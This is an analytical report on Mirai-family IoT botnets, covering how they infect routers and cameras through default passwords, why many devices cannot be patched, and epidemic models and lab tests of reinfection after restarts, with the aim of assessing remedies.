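# Unpatchable IoT devices and reinfection in Mirai-family botnets

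## How Mirai infects a device, and why the device often cannot be fixed

Mirai is a family of malicious programs that take over cheap internet-connected devices, mostly home routers, security cameras and the digital video recorders that store camera footage. These are called Internet of Things (IoT) devices, meaning everyday objects with a small computer and a network connection inside. An infected device becomes a bot, which an outside operator controls, and a set of bots is a botnet. Operators have used Mirai botnets mainly for distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attacks, in which thousands of devices send junk traffic to one target until it can no longer serve real visitors.

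Mirai came out of a protection racket aimed at video game servers. *Mirai and Its Heirs*, a 2026 retrospective by the internet-scanning company Censys, traces it to Paras Jha and Josiah White. Their firm, ProTraf Solutions, sold DDoS protection to operators of Minecraft servers and also launched the attacks it offered to stop. They built Mirai in 2016 with a third partner, Dalton Norman. That September, a Mirai botnet flooded the website of the security journalist Brian Krebs with about 620 gigabits of traffic per second, a record at the time. On September 30, one of the creators published the source code on a hacking forum under the name Anna-senpai. Three weeks later, a botnet built on the leaked code attacked Dyn, a company that helps browsers find websites, making Twitter, Netflix and many other sites unreachable.

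Mirai's three creators eventually pleaded guilty, but by then anybody could run a copy. In *Understanding the Mirai Botnet*, the main academic study of the outbreak, Antonakakis, April and colleagues found 33 clusters of command servers, which operators use to send orders, with no infrastructure in common. They estimated that the botnet peaked at about 600,000 infected devices in late November 2016.

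### The infection cycle

The original Mirai logged in to devices with usernames and passwords it already had, so it did not need a software flaw. Tierney (2016), in *What is Mirai?*, would not call this a hack. The device had to run a remote login service (usually Telnet, an old text-based way of controlling a machine from afar), accept a factory password, and be exposed, meaning reachable from the open internet. *Mirai Botnet*, an analysis of the 2016 attacks by the security firm Flashpoint, stressed that a default password poses little threat on a device that the internet cannot reach. Home routers often block uninvited connections, but many IoT devices ship with Universal Plug and Play, a convenience feature that opens a path through the router without any action by the owner.

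Antonakakis and colleagues reconstructed Mirai's infection cycle from the leaked code. A bot sends short connection requests to random internet addresses, skipping the ranges on a built-in list. When an address answers, the bot tries ten username and password pairs, drawn at random from a list of 62. If one pair works, the bot sends the address and the login to a report server. A separate program, the loader, then logs in to the device, determines which system it runs, and installs a version of Mirai compiled for its processor.

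The new copy deletes its own file from the device, disguises its name among the running programs, and shuts down the login service it used to get in. It also kills rival malware, including other versions of Mirai. The device then waits for attack orders and scans for more devices to infect.

Each bot only has to send small packets and guess passwords, because the loader installs the malware. Antonakakis and colleagues estimated that most bots scanned at less than 250 bytes per second. They call this a strict underestimate, but it is still tiny. The botnet's reach came from the number of bots. An older family, known as Bashlite or Gafgyt, had guessed factory passwords on similar devices with six usernames and 14 passwords. Mirai had a longer list, and its scanner searched much faster because it did not keep track of each request while it waited for an answer.

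### What a restart removes

Because Mirai deletes its file, the only remaining copy is in working memory, which is erased when the device loses power. A restart therefore ends the infection. The device then loads its firmware, the built-in software that the maker installed, from permanent storage, and the firmware restores the same login service with the same password. Mirai had closed that service to other intruders, but after the restart it is open again, and the first botnet to find the device can infect it. A flaw in cameras and recorders from the Chinese maker XiongMai is an extreme case. According to GCVE's *CVE-2017-16725* (2017), an entry in a public vulnerability database, an affected device is more vulnerable after a reboot than before, with Telnet accessible.

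Unlike some later malware, Mirai was not designed to survive a restart. Sophos's *Exposing the Risks of the Internet of Things* attributes this to the fact that many infected devices are never rebooted, and those that are will soon be reinfected by another bot.

The best-known early warning that rebooted devices would be reinfected came from KrebsOnSecurity (2016), Brian Krebs's news site, on October 1, 2016. Its report on the leak of Mirai's source code said that a reboot wipes the malware, but that experts expected vulnerable devices to be "re-infected within minutes of a reboot" because so many bots were constantly scanning. At the end of the month, Dobbins and Bjarnason (2016), two analysts at the network security company Arbor, gave the mean time to compromise of a vulnerable device as "10 minutes or less" in *Mirai Threat Summary*. They concluded that a rebooted device would almost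 certainly be compromised again soon.

Neither text describes a measurement behind the figure, but data from Antonakakis and colleagues allow a rough check. They monitored a network telescope, a block of 4.7 million mostly unused addresses whose incoming traffic reveals scanning bots, and counted 116.2 billion Mirai probes between the start of August 2016 and the end of February 2017. That is about 24,700 probes per address in 212 days, or one every twelve minutes. A probe only finds a device, and the bot must then guess its login. If all 62 login pairs were equally likely to be among the ten that a bot tries, roughly one visit in six would infect a device with one of those logins, and the average wait would be about 75 minutes. This estimate covers only Mirai, and Bashlite was targeting the same devices. Waits also vary widely around the average, so many devices would have been infected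 in the first few minutes. "Within minutes" therefore seems right for the first probe but somewhat fast for the average infection.

Whether reinfection takes ten minutes or 75 hardly matters to most owners, because the device is infected nearly all the time either way. If the infection lifetime, L, is the time from infection to the next restart, and the reinfection time, R, is the time from when the device comes back clean to its next infection, then over the long run the device is infected for a share L / (L + R) of the time. With one restart a month, that share is 99.98% if reinfection takes ten minutes and 99.8% if it takes 75. Even with a restart every day and a reinfection time of 75 minutes, the device is infected 95% of the time. Restarts therefore achieve very little unless something else changes while the device is clean.

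*Heightened DDoS Threat Posed by Mirai and Other Botnets*, an alert from the US government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, advised owners to disconnect the device, reboot it while it was offline, and change the password before reconnecting it. If an owner reconnected the device first, it might be reinfected before the password was changed. On many devices, however, the owner cannot change the password.

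### Why the weakness stays

Several different things can keep a device vulnerable after a restart, and they call for different remedies.

| Why the device stays vulnerable | What would fix it | Unpatchable? |
|---|---|---|
| The password is fixed in the firmware, or the owner cannot change it for the exposed service | New firmware from the maker | Yes, unless the maker releases it |
| The maker never produced an update | New firmware from the maker | Yes |
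| The maker has ended support | In practice, a new device | Yes |
| An update or a password setting exists, but nobody uses it | Action by the owner, or automatic updates | No |

"Unpatchable" here means that the flaw will, in practice, remain for as long as the device is in use. Only the first three rows meet this definition. Reports about Mirai often treat all four as one condition, and XiongMai, the case they cite most, shows how easy it is to confuse them.

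XiongMai sells circuit boards and software to other companies, which build them into cameras and recorders under their own brands. Flashpoint found that these products had a Telnet password fixed in the firmware and lacked the tools needed to disable it. The web settings page has no record of this login, and the device's startup script also starts Telnet. Even if an owner follows the usual advice and changes the password on the settings page, the device still accepts the old login over Telnet. Flashpoint counted more than 515,000 vulnerable devices in October 2016. On the day of the Dyn attack, KrebsOnSecurity (2016) called many such products "essentially unfixable" and a danger to others until someone unplugs them.

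XiongMai disputed this within days. According to KrebsOnSecurity (2016), the company said that it had issued a firmware fix in September 2015, that devices shipped since then had Telnet switched off, and that it would recall millions of older products. If the fix existed and worked on the devices Flashpoint had counted, then many of that half million could have been patched, but their owners had not installed the update. Krebs said at the time that researchers were testing the claim.

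Two years later, Zach Wikholm of Flashpoint told KrebsOnSecurity (2018) that the recall seemed never to have happened. The Austrian security firm SEC Consult had also found further serious flaws in the remote-access system of XiongMai devices. It gave the company seven months' notice and published its findings in October 2018, when none of the flaws had been fixed. The US agency CISA's advisory on the same flaws, *Hangzhou Xiongmai Technology Co., Ltd XMeye P2P Cloud Server*, states that XiongMai "has not provided mitigations". The company again responded with a list of changes, and SEC Consult's Johannes Greil again said that, as far as he could tell, none had been made. Boards from this one manufacturer therefore provide examples of a fixed password, flaws with no update, and possibly an update that nobody installed.

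Even when an update exists, it may be hard for owners to get. More than 100 brands sold XiongMai hardware under their own names, and KrebsOnSecurity found that about half of them had no website. An owner who wanted the 2015 firmware would have had to find out who made the board inside the device.

A hard-coded password makes a device unpatchable only until the maker removes it. CERT/CC's *Zmodo ZP-NE14-S DVR and ZP-IBH-13W cameras contain hard-coded credentials* (2016), a notice from a US centre that coordinates the disclosure of software flaws, describes almost the same fault in another brand's recorders and cameras: a Telnet login that the owner can neither change nor switch off. Zmodo released new firmware in August 2016, about three months after the centre first notified the company, and asked owners to install it through a phone app. After that, fixing the fault depended on owners installing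 the update.

Sierra Wireless's mobile-network gateways are among the easiest infected devices to fix. CISA's *Sierra Wireless Mitigations Against Mirai Malware* emphasized that Mirai exploited no hardware or software vulnerability in them. Owners had left the factory password in place and could change it in a menu, so restarting the gateway and setting a new password fixes the problem. Krebs's October 1 article gave the same remedy for vulnerable devices in general, but it would not have worked on a XiongMai camera, and Tierney thought that the password could not be changed on most of the devices Mirai infected.

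Owners are also poor at maintaining their devices. Bursztein, a co-author of the academic study, describes IoT devices in his retrospective *Inside the infamous Mirai IoT Botnet* as things people set up and forget, and argues for mandatory automatic updates. His example is Deutsche Telekom. In November 2016 a Mirai variant attacked the company's routers through a flaw in their remote management and knocked some 900,000 customers offline. Deutsche Telekom could update the routers without its customers' help, and it patched them soon afterwards. Antonakakis and colleagues suggest that infections faded gradually because the patch may have needed a reboot to take effect, which would also have removed the malware.

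Automatic updates cannot help once the manufacturer stops producing them. Antonakakis and colleagues warned that the end of support can leave hundreds of thousands of working IoT devices unprotected, and compared them with the computers still running Windows XP. Censys makes the same point about end-of-life products, which never receive a fix. It nevertheless concludes by grouping people who fail to update firmware and people who keep end-of-life devices together as careless consumers. A campaign to make owners update their cameras might shrink the first group considerably, but it would not change the second, because those owners have no update to install.

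An unpatchable device can still be made unreachable from the open internet. Tierney advised owners to block outside access to the login service. Dobbins and Bjarnason pointed out that internet providers could filter such connections for all their customers, though they told providers to test for side effects first. The flaw remains, but a bot on the open internet can no longer find the device. The device therefore leaves the vulnerable pool, which is the set of devices that a given botnet could infect at a given moment because they are flawed, switched on and reachable.

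### Why the owner cannot replace one part

As Censys explains, the firmware of most consumer IoT devices ships as a signed, monolithic image. "Monolithic" means the operating system, web server, built-in accounts and the maker's own programs come in a single file. An update replaces the whole file, so the owner can't update one component separately, as they could update the browser on a personal computer. "Signed" means the maker has used a secret cryptographic key to add a signature to the file, which the device checks before installing an update. If anyone has changed even one password or program in the file, the check fails and the device rejects the update. Only the holder of the key can produce a version that passes, so an owner who knows which component is faulty still has to wait for the maker to fix it.

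The maker may not know that the component is there. Chip manufacturers supply a software kit with their chips, device makers build on the kit, and brands add their own layer on top. Censys gives the example of Boa, a small web server that its developers abandoned in 2005 and that more than 500,000 internet hosts still ran in July 2026. Boa often arrives inside the chip maker's kit. A company further down the chain can issue regular firmware updates for its own programs and leave Boa untouched, assuming someone else has taken care of it.

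Signature checks are only part of the reason owners cannot fix these devices. SEC Consult found in 2018 that XiongMai's devices did not check firmware signatures, but an owner without the source code, tools or expertise still could not build replacement firmware. SEC Consult also showed that an attacker imitating XiongMai's update server could install malicious firmware that, unlike Mirai, would survive a reboot. Requiring signed firmware blocks this attack, but it also prevents owners from installing their own firmware.

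Antonakakis and colleagues recommend that manufacturers build new devices with separate modules that an update can safely overwrite, a way to roll back a failed update, and cryptography light enough for a small processor. These changes don't help devices that are already installed.

### Three claims about persistence

"Mirai keeps coming back" can mean at least three things, and they need different evidence.

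- A single device, cleaned but not fixed, is infected again within minutes or hours.
- The same individual devices stay infected for years, perhaps with short breaks.
- The vulnerable pool as a whole does not shrink.

Krebs's statement of October 1, 2016 and the ten-minute figure from Dobbins and Bjarnason both concern quick reinfection. A researcher can test how quickly it happens by restarting a vulnerable device, leaving it exposed and measuring the time until it is reinfected.

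It is much harder to establish whether the same devices stay infected for years, because home connections keep changing their internet addresses, which makes it difficult to recognize a device over time. Antonakakis and colleagues saw Mirai probes from 55.4 million addresses in seven months, although the botnet never had much more than 600,000 devices at once. When an address stops scanning, the owner may have fixed the device, or the device may have moved to another address. A recorder that nobody restarts could also stay infected for years without being reinfected.

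The number of vulnerable devices in use depends on how many are added as well as how many are removed or fixed. Suppose that makers sell a million vulnerable cameras a year, and that each is used for five years and never patched. The total then holds steady at five million, even though every camera is gone within five years. Censys makes this claim when it describes a "steady supply of vulnerable devices" that manufacturers and owners keep replenishing. The claim would still hold even if individual devices dropped out fairly quickly. KrebsOnSecurity raised the same worry in 2016, citing a forecast by the research firm Gartner that 5.5 million new things would go online every day that year. But the forecast covered all connected things and doesn't show how many of them a bot could log in to.

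A botnet can shrink even when devices are reinfected quickly. The article in which Krebs warned of reinfection within minutes also quotes the forum post that came with the leaked code. In it, Anna-senpai wrote that Mirai used to gather up to 380,000 bots through Telnet, but that internet providers had started "cleaning up their act" since the attack on Krebs's site, and the maximum was now about 300,000 and falling. A botnet operator's figures may be unreliable, though he had little reason to understate them. If he was right, Mirai lost about a fifth of its bots even though any device still exposed was likely to be reinfected soon after a restart.

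## What epidemic models predict when devices can be reinfected

The formula L / (L + R), for the share of time a device spends infected, treats the reinfection time R as fixed. But R grows as the botnet shrinks, because a clean device stays clean until a bot finds it, and that takes longer when there are fewer bots. So when internet providers cut off some of Mirai's bots in September 2016, every other vulnerable device stayed clean slightly longer after its next restart, which reduced the number of bots further. It takes an epidemic model to work out whether this feedback would stop at a somewhat smaller botnet or continue until no bots are left.

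Epidemic models sort a population into groups and describe how quickly members move between them. Acarali, Rajarajan and colleagues (2019), in *Modelling the Spread of Botnet Malware in IoT-Based Wireless Sensor Networks*, credit Kephart and White with bringing the method from medicine to computer viruses. *Targeted Quarantine Strategies Mitigate SIS-model Cyber Epidemics on Complex Networks* (2026) matches the main versions to kinds of malware. In a susceptible-infected (SI) model, an infected device never recovers. In a susceptible-infected-removed (SIR) model, a patch makes the device immune. In a susceptible-infected-susceptible (SIS) model, a cleaned device is immediately vulnerable again.

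The susceptible-infected-susceptible (SIS) model fits Mirai on a camera with a fixed password, because the camera can be reinfected after the malware is removed. Acarali and colleagues also use SIS for patched devices, because botnet operators keep adding new exploits. That seems too pessimistic for a device whose only weakness was a factory password, but it is reasonable for a router with many flaws.

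### The equation

Let N be the number of devices in the vulnerable pool and I the number currently infected. In an otherwise clean pool, each bot infects b new devices per hour. Once some of the pool is infected, a share I/N of the devices a bot could have infected already carry the malware, so its rate drops to b(1 − I/N). Meanwhile, restarts clean infected devices at a rate g per hour. The number of infected devices therefore changes by

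dI/dt = bI(1 − I/N) − gI

At the start, I/N is close to zero and the botnet grows at the rate b − g. Growth slows as the pool fills up, and it stops when b(1 − I/N) equals g, which means that the infected share is

I/N = 1 − g/b

If g is larger than b, bots disappear faster than they infect new devices, even in a clean pool, and the infection dies out. The ratio b/g, which epidemiologists call the basic reproduction number, is the number of devices that one bot infects in a clean pool before it restarts. The infection persists if this ratio is above one.

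This agrees with the formula for a single device. At equilibrium, the average infection lifetime L is 1/g and the average reinfection time R is 1/(b − g), so L / (L + R) is again 1 − g/b.

### A worked example

We can estimate b and g from Mirai's early growth and the median lifetime of a Hajime infection. Antonakakis and colleagues give Mirai's initial doubling time as 75 minutes in one place and 76 in another; 76 minutes corresponds to growth of about 0.55 per hour. *Measurement and Analysis of Hajime, a Peer-to-peer IoT Botnet* (Herwig, Harvey and colleagues, 2019) reports a median infection lifetime of about five hours for Hajime, which competes with Mirai for many of the same devices. If restarts happen at a constant rate, that median makes g about 0.14 per hour. Early growth equals b − g, so b is about 0.69 per hour and b/g is about 4.9. At that ratio, the infection in the model settles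 at 80% of the pool.

The inputs come from two botnets about a year and a half apart, so the 80% is an illustration, not an estimate for either botnet. It is still useful for comparing remedies.

Restarts alone would end the epidemic only if they pushed g above 0.69, which means restarting every device about 16 times a day. Doubling the restart rate lowers the infected share only from 80% to 60%. Even if the owners of 99% of the infected devices all restarted them at once, the remaining bots would rebuild the botnet to half its former size in a little over eight hours.

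Shrinking the pool is much more effective, because b depends on N. *IoT Security* (2018) derives this for Mirai's random scanning. A bot's rate of new infections is its scan rate, times the chance that an address belongs to a clean vulnerable device, times the chance of guessing the login (about 15% in the paper). Halving N doubles the time a bot needs to find a vulnerable device, so it also halves b.

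| Pool remaining | b per hour | Share of remaining pool infected | Fall in number of infected devices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.69 | 80% | – |
| 75% | 0.51 | 73% | 31% |
| 50% | 0.34 | 60% | 63% |
| 25% | 0.17 | 19% | 94% |
| 20% | 0.14 | about 0% | about 100% |

These numbers follow from the number of clean devices at equilibrium, which is always 20% of the original pool, however large the remaining pool is. At that level, each bot infects just enough devices to replace itself. The rest of the remaining pool is infected. Taking one vulnerable device off the internet therefore reduces the long-run number of infected devices by one, and once only 20% of the original pool remains, the botnet can't sustain itself.

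### How reliable are the inputs?

The doubling time is the weaker of the two. Antonakakis and colleagues saw 834 devices scanning within the first minute, 11,000 infected within ten minutes and 64,500 within 20 hours. Going from one device to 64,500 in 20 hours takes 16 doublings of 75 minutes each, which is probably how they got the figure. But the growth was far from steady. At that rate, each bot would infect fewer than one device per hour, so a single bot could not have led to 834 within a minute. A server at a hosting company had scanned the internet for about two hours that morning, finishing some 40 minutes before the botnet appeared, and may well have found the first victims. Leaving out this head start changes the estimated doubling time a lot.

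| Growth counted from | Doubling time | b/g | Infected share at equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| One device at the start | 76 minutes | 4.9 | 80% |
| 834 devices after one minute | 3.2 hours | 2.6 | 61% |
| 11,000 devices after ten minutes | 7.8 hours | 1.6 | 39% |

The last column also gives the share of the pool that would have to be removed to end the epidemic, since both equal 1 − g/b. At the slowest of these growth rates, removing 39% would be enough.

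Other evidence from 2016 is mixed. Network telescope data implied that a clean device was reinfected after about 75 minutes on average. The model gives 1.8 hours with the 76-minute doubling time and 11 hours with the slowest growth rate, so the telescope data support the high estimate. But Flashpoint counted more than 515,000 vulnerable XiongMai devices in October 2016, while Mirai's steady state that September was 200,000 to 300,000 bots. If all the XiongMai devices were open to Mirai, it had infected at most 58% of the vulnerable devices.

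The average lifetime of seven hours that the example assumes may be too short. With a constant restart rate and a median of five hours, only about 4% of infections should last more than a day, but Herwig and colleagues found 18% in one stable period and 24% in another. These long infections raise the average lifetime, and the equilibrium depends on the average, not the median. If the average were 24 hours, the infected share would be above 90% with the 76-minute doubling time. Herwig and colleagues also could not confirm that restarts ended the infections. If many bots disappeared from view for other reasons, the true g is lower still.

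So the model doesn't establish what share of vulnerable devices Mirai held. The direction of the results is more robust, because in every row of the table, removing devices from the pool reduces infections more than proportionally, while restarting devices more often has a smaller effect.

### One owner, and the whole pool over several years

Restarts look even worse for a single owner. If a device is reinfected 21 minutes after each restart, as in one laboratory test, an owner who restarts it every day has a clean device for 21 minutes out of 1,440, or 1.5% of the time. No single owner's restarts noticeably change the number of bots, so R really is fixed for that owner. R gets longer only if many devices leave the pool, and most of those belong to other people.

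Over years, the pool itself changes. Let a be the number of vulnerable devices that people connect each year and d the share of the pool that they scrap or disconnect each year. Then

dN/dt = a − dN

and the pool tends towards a/d. With an average service life of five years, d is 0.2. If the inflow then stops completely, the pool halves in about 3.5 years and falls to 20% of its original size, the threshold in the worked example, after about eight. This assumes that devices of every age are equally likely to go out of use. If every device instead lasted exactly five years, the pool would halve in two and a half years and reach the threshold in four.

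The number of bots would fall as the pool shrank. Infections settle within a day or two, while the pool changes over years, so the number of bots at any time should be close to the equilibrium for the current N. In the worked example, permanently halving the inflow would eventually cut infections by 63% without any patching. Patching may well be unable to shrink the pool when devices have no available update, but scrapping devices does shrink it, and so do filters at internet providers. If filters took a further 20% of the pool out of reach each year, d would double and the pool would tend towards half its former size.

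The pool can also grow without anyone buying a device. When a botnet's operator adds a new exploit, the pool immediately expands to include devices the botnet couldn't infect before, which can offset several years of devices being scrapped. In March 2018, Hajime roughly doubled in size within two days of receiving an exploit for MikroTik routers.

### What published models add

Most published models of IoT botnets keep the SIS core and add network layout, batteries, or a period of protection after cleaning.

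Farooq and Zhu (2019), in *Modeling, Analysis, and Mitigation of Dynamic Botnet Formation in Wireless IoT Networks*, study malware that spreads over short-range radio, so a bot can infect only nearby devices. They use "patching" for anything that returns a device to a clean state, including restarting it, and a patched device can be reinfected. They argue that some vulnerability always remains and that the attacker can adapt. Their condition for a bot-free network has the same form as g > b. The patching rate must exceed the product of the malware's spreading rate, the share of vulnerable devices, the chance that a transmission succeeds, and the average number of neighbours.

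Farooq and Zhu's example has 300 devices per square kilometre with a range of 100 metres, which gives each device about nine neighbours. With 70% of devices vulnerable and each bot making one attempt every 1,000 seconds, the condition requires every device to restart about every 160 seconds. They chose these values for illustration, but the result agrees with the simpler model in that a restart rate high enough to end the epidemic would make the devices useless.

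They also simulated an outbreak on the map of 652 public Wi-Fi hotspots in Manhattan. They began with about 40% of the devices infected, and the malware reached about 92% when there was no patching. Once patching started, the share of clean devices rose above their targets of 70%, 80% and 90%. They attribute this to isolated hotspots and clusters, which were hard for the malware to reach. This is encouraging for networks in which malware has to pass from neighbour to neighbour, but it is weak evidence about Mirai, which can reach any exposed device from anywhere.

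In Farooq and Zhu's model, bots also pass commands to one another, and a restart erases those commands. Patching can therefore stop commands from circulating well before it removes the malware. With their numbers, restarting devices every seven or eight minutes would be enough to prevent the operator from coordinating an attack, though the devices would still be infected. This does not apply to Mirai, whose bots take orders directly from a command server.

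Acarali and colleagues model battery-powered sensors whose bots can scan the whole internet at random, scan their own local network, or infect direct neighbours. In simulations, random scanning could take over the entire population, while local spread stayed limited unless the bots were very active or the sensors densely packed. Faster scanning made infections rise more sharply, then fall more sharply as the extra traffic drained the batteries. They conclude that an operator does better with slow scanning and a long reach.

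The result about reach should also apply to routers and cameras, since it depends only on how many targets a bot can find. The fall in infections should not apply to them, because it happens when infected sensors run out of power and the model has no new devices to replace them, whereas a camera plugged into the wall can scan for years. In the terms used above, Acarali and colleagues set a to zero and let infection raise d.

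*Internet malware propagation* (2026) adds two stages: a delay between a device's first contact with the malware and the moment it starts spreading it, and a period of temporary immunity after cleaning. The paper uses illustrative parameter values. To add temporary immunity to the worked example, suppose that every restart came with protection lasting a week on average, perhaps because the internet provider blocks the login service for that time. The threshold would still be g = b, so the infection would not die out. But the infected share would fall from 80% with restarts alone to about 3%, because most devices would be protected at any given moment.

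### Servers that scan

All of these thresholds assume that new infections come only from existing bots. Operators can also rent a server and scan from there, as somebody did on Mirai's first morning. Let s be the rate at which servers infect each clean device. The equation becomes

dI/dt = (bI/N + s)(N − I) − gI

When I is zero, the right-hand side is now sN, which is positive. The botnet can therefore restart even when no devices are infected, and no value of g eliminates it permanently. Shrinking the pool doesn't reduce s either, because a server that scans the whole address space returns to each device equally often regardless of how many others there are.

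Shrinking the pool still helps when there is no threshold. In the worked example, removing 90% of the devices would make the infection die out if there were no servers. If servers infect each clean device once a day on average, about 31% of the remaining devices stay infected, which is 3% of the original pool. The botnet is then some 96% smaller than before.

Evidence suggests that servers matter a lot in practice. Griffioen's *Examining mirai's battle over the internet of things* tracked infections worldwide using 7,500 honeypots, 300 million infection attempts and a flaw in Mirai's random number generator. It found that these botnets are "not self-sustaining". Mirai and its variants would die out without continuous bootstrapping, meaning new infections seeded from outside the population of bots. In the model's terms, b was smaller than g, which contradicts the worked example, where b is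 nearly five times g.

The contradiction may be partly due to the 76-minute doubling time, which already includes the results of a server's scan. But even the slowest growth rate in the table leaves b above g, and fewer botnets were competing for the same devices in 2016.

If Griffioen is right, operators keep these botnets alive by repeatedly reseeding them, and stopping the servers could end a botnet when restarting devices can't. The supply of vulnerable devices would still limit a botnet's size but would not be enough to sustain it. Small reductions in b would also have more effect. In a later dissertation, *Cyber Threat Intelligence* (2022), Griffioen tried to slow Mirai with tarpits, which are decoys that hold a bot's connection open so that it has less time to scan. A tarpit lowers b without cleaning or removing any device.

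### Rival botnets

Competition between botnets complicates these predictions. Hajime and Mirai both block some of the ways into a device they infect, which largely keeps rivals out until the device restarts. When two such botnets target the same devices, each can spread only to those that neither holds.

In the worked example, established botnets leave 20% of the pool clean. A newcomer that spreads just as well finds only a fifth as many targets as it would in an empty pool, so its rate of new infections is 0.14 per hour instead of 0.69. That equals the rate at which it loses bots to restarts, so it can't grow without outside help. This might reconcile Griffioen's finding with a high b/g, because each botnet could look unable to sustain itself simply because the others had occupied the pool. But Griffioen's conclusion covers Mirai and its variants together, which suggests that b was too low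 even without the crowding.

The effect of shutting down botnet servers depends on which explanation is correct. If crowding is the reason, shutting down one operator's servers mostly frees devices for rival operators. The bots stay infected until they restart, half of them within five hours in the example, and rivals then infect them, so the total number of infected devices soon returns to its earlier level. If b is below g even in an empty pool, shutting down every operator's servers would end the infection.

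The equations also predict that when botnets compete for the same devices, the one with the highest b/g eventually drives out all the others. Something like this may have happened in October 2016, when the original Mirai botnet, which had dominated in late September, gave way to two newer ones. But dozens of Mirai botnets were active over the following months, which the model would not predict if they all competed for the same devices. Antonakakis and colleagues found 48 different login lists in the malware samples they collected, so the botnets' pools of devices probably overlapped only in part. Each operator may have had some devices that few others could log in to.

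### Devices that differ

The simple model also treats all devices alike. Suppose instead that 10% of the pool restarts only once a month, while the rest behaves as in the worked example. The average infection lifetime then rises from about seven hours to 78, and b/g rises from 4.9 to 54. Ending the epidemic by removing devices at random would now require removing 98% of the pool. But removing only the rarely restarted 10% would bring b/g down to about 4.5. These devices act as a reservoir that keeps reinfecting the others, so a clean-up that misses them achieves far less than one would expect from the number of devices it removes.

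Farooq and Zhu find a similar pattern for devices with many neighbours. Restarting these hubs causes the most disruption, so their cost-minimizing schedule avoids restarting them where possible. Under strict targets for the share of clean devices, however, the schedule has to restart the hubs more often despite the disruption.

For Mirai, the most important differences may be between internet providers. On September 21, 2016, ten networks contained 44.3% of its bots and a hundred contained 78.6%. If the vulnerable devices were distributed the same way, filters in those hundred networks would bring the pool in the original example very close to its threshold. If there were a reservoir of rarely restarted devices, the same filters would fall well short unless most of the reservoir was in the same networks.

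## Laboratory tests of restarts and reinfection

Measuring the reinfection time R takes little equipment. A researcher connects a vulnerable device to the open internet, waits for a bot to infect it, restarts it and times how long it takes to be infected again. In Mirai's first few years, researchers published three tests on real devices that used this method or a similar one.

### One camera and one video recorder

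Robert Graham, who runs the security firm Errata Security, ran a test in 2016 with a $55 JideTech camera. He put the camera behind a small computer that acted as a router and kept it apart from his home network. Mirai infected the camera after 98 seconds, according to Paganini's *How the Mirai botnet hacks a security camera in a few seconds*. The malware guessed the Telnet password and made the camera download the full program.

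Graham timed a first infection, not a reinfection, but this makes no difference for malware that a restart erases, because a bot finds the same open login either way. The bigger problem is that this was a single run. If the average wait were 75 minutes, the rough estimate from 2016 telescope data, a bot would still infect the camera within 98 seconds about one time in fifty. The result therefore makes such a long average unlikely, but it doesn't show whether two minutes or twenty was typical. A camera that lasted three hours would also probably not have made the news, so the published time may be shorter than usual.

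Johannes Ullrich of the SANS Technology Institute, a security training organisation, ran a longer test in August 2017, just after someone leaked about 1,700 addresses of devices with default passwords. *An Update On DVR Malware* (Ullrich, 2017) describes how he connected a video recorder with a well-known factory password to an ordinary small-business cable line. Many bots close Telnet once they are in, which would have ended the experiment after one infection, so he plugged the recorder into a remote-controlled socket that cut the power every five minutes.

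During the test, which ran for 45 hours and 42 minutes, 1,254 different addresses used the correct password, an average of one every 2.2 minutes. Each restart took a little under 30 seconds, so the recorder was available for about four and a half minutes per cycle. If the visits came at random, about nine cycles in ten included at least one visit.

Ullrich treats each of these logins as a compromise. His data don't quite support this, because his firewall blocked all outgoing traffic from the recorder. This kept the recorder from attacking anyone, but it would also have stopped malware that has the device download the main program, as in Graham's test. The 1,254 addresses are better read as opportunities for infection.

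Even so, one opportunity every two minutes is far more than the telescope estimate implied. Ullrich saw dozens of variants, and his recorder had one of the best-known passwords, whereas the telescope estimate treated every login on Mirai's list as equally likely. He put the number of machines scanning for Telnet at a steady 100,000 to 150,000, so he thought another 1,700 vulnerable devices would not matter.

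Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices, had records for 592 of the addresses that Ullrich recorded logging in, and he recognised the usual cheap routers, recorders and storage units among them. So at least a good part of the logins came from bots. This is compatible with Griffioen's finding that Mirai botnets depend on servers to reseed them, since bots can do most of the scanning and still disappear faster than they recruit replacements.

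### Seven devices, restarted and put back online

The fullest test is the laboratory part of *Cleaning Up the Internet of Evil Things*, a 2019 study by Çetin, Gañán and colleagues. The researchers tested seven vulnerable devices: a camera, a printer, a home router, three network storage units and a satellite TV receiver. All were in their default state, with open network ports and factory passwords. The researchers infected each one with a copy of Mirai that their honeypot had caught, connected the device to the public internet, waited until it sent malicious traffic, and then restarted it.

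After the restart, none of the seven devices was running the malware or sending malicious traffic. The Mirai file remained on one device because that device kept its files in permanent storage, but nothing started it. This is good direct evidence for the usual claim that a restart ends a Mirai infection.

The researchers then reconnected the clean devices and watched their outgoing traffic for signs of a new infection. They did this three times per device.

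| Device | Mean time to reinfection |
|---|---|
| Router | 1 min 50 s |
| Satellite TV receiver | 5 min 35 s |
| Storage unit 1 | 14 min 35 s |
| Printer | 19 min 0 s |
| Storage unit 3 | 37 min 47 s |
| Storage unit 2 | 47 min 9 s |
| Camera | No infection in 48 hours |

Çetin and colleagues write that five out of six devices were reinfected within an hour, but their table lists seven devices and gives reinfection times for six, with an average of 21 minutes. The table matches the description of the equipment, so "five out of six" is probably a mistake.

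With only three runs per device, the mean times are imprecise. If the waits are random in the way the epidemic models assume, a mean of 14 minutes 35 seconds from three runs is compatible with a true mean anywhere between about 6 and 71 minutes, so the differences among the storage units could be due to chance. The 26-fold gap between the router and the slowest storage unit is harder to explain by chance, and may reflect how many botnets had the right password for each. "Within an hour" is a safer summary than any single figure in the table.

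Bots tried to infect the camera, but after one failed login its Telnet service refused all further attempts for 30 minutes. Mirai normally tries ten logins in a row. With this lockout, a bot gets only one guess, and a wrong guess also blocks every other bot until the 30 minutes are over.

A rough calculation suggests that the lockout might delay infection rather than prevent it. Suppose the camera's login was one of the 62 on Mirai's original list, all equally likely to come first. At one guess per half hour, a bot would take about 30 hours on average to guess the login, and the camera would stay uninfected for 48 hours about one time in five. The protection would be better if attempts during the lockout extended it. Even a 30-hour delay is a large improvement on 21 minutes, and a small piece of login software provides it on a camera that still has its factory password.

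### Where the timings apply

The test measures how quickly bots infect a device that anyone can reach and whose password the bots already have, but not how many household devices are this exposed. Unlike the laboratory device, a household device may be behind a router that blocks outside connections, have a changed password, or be unplugged for most of the week.

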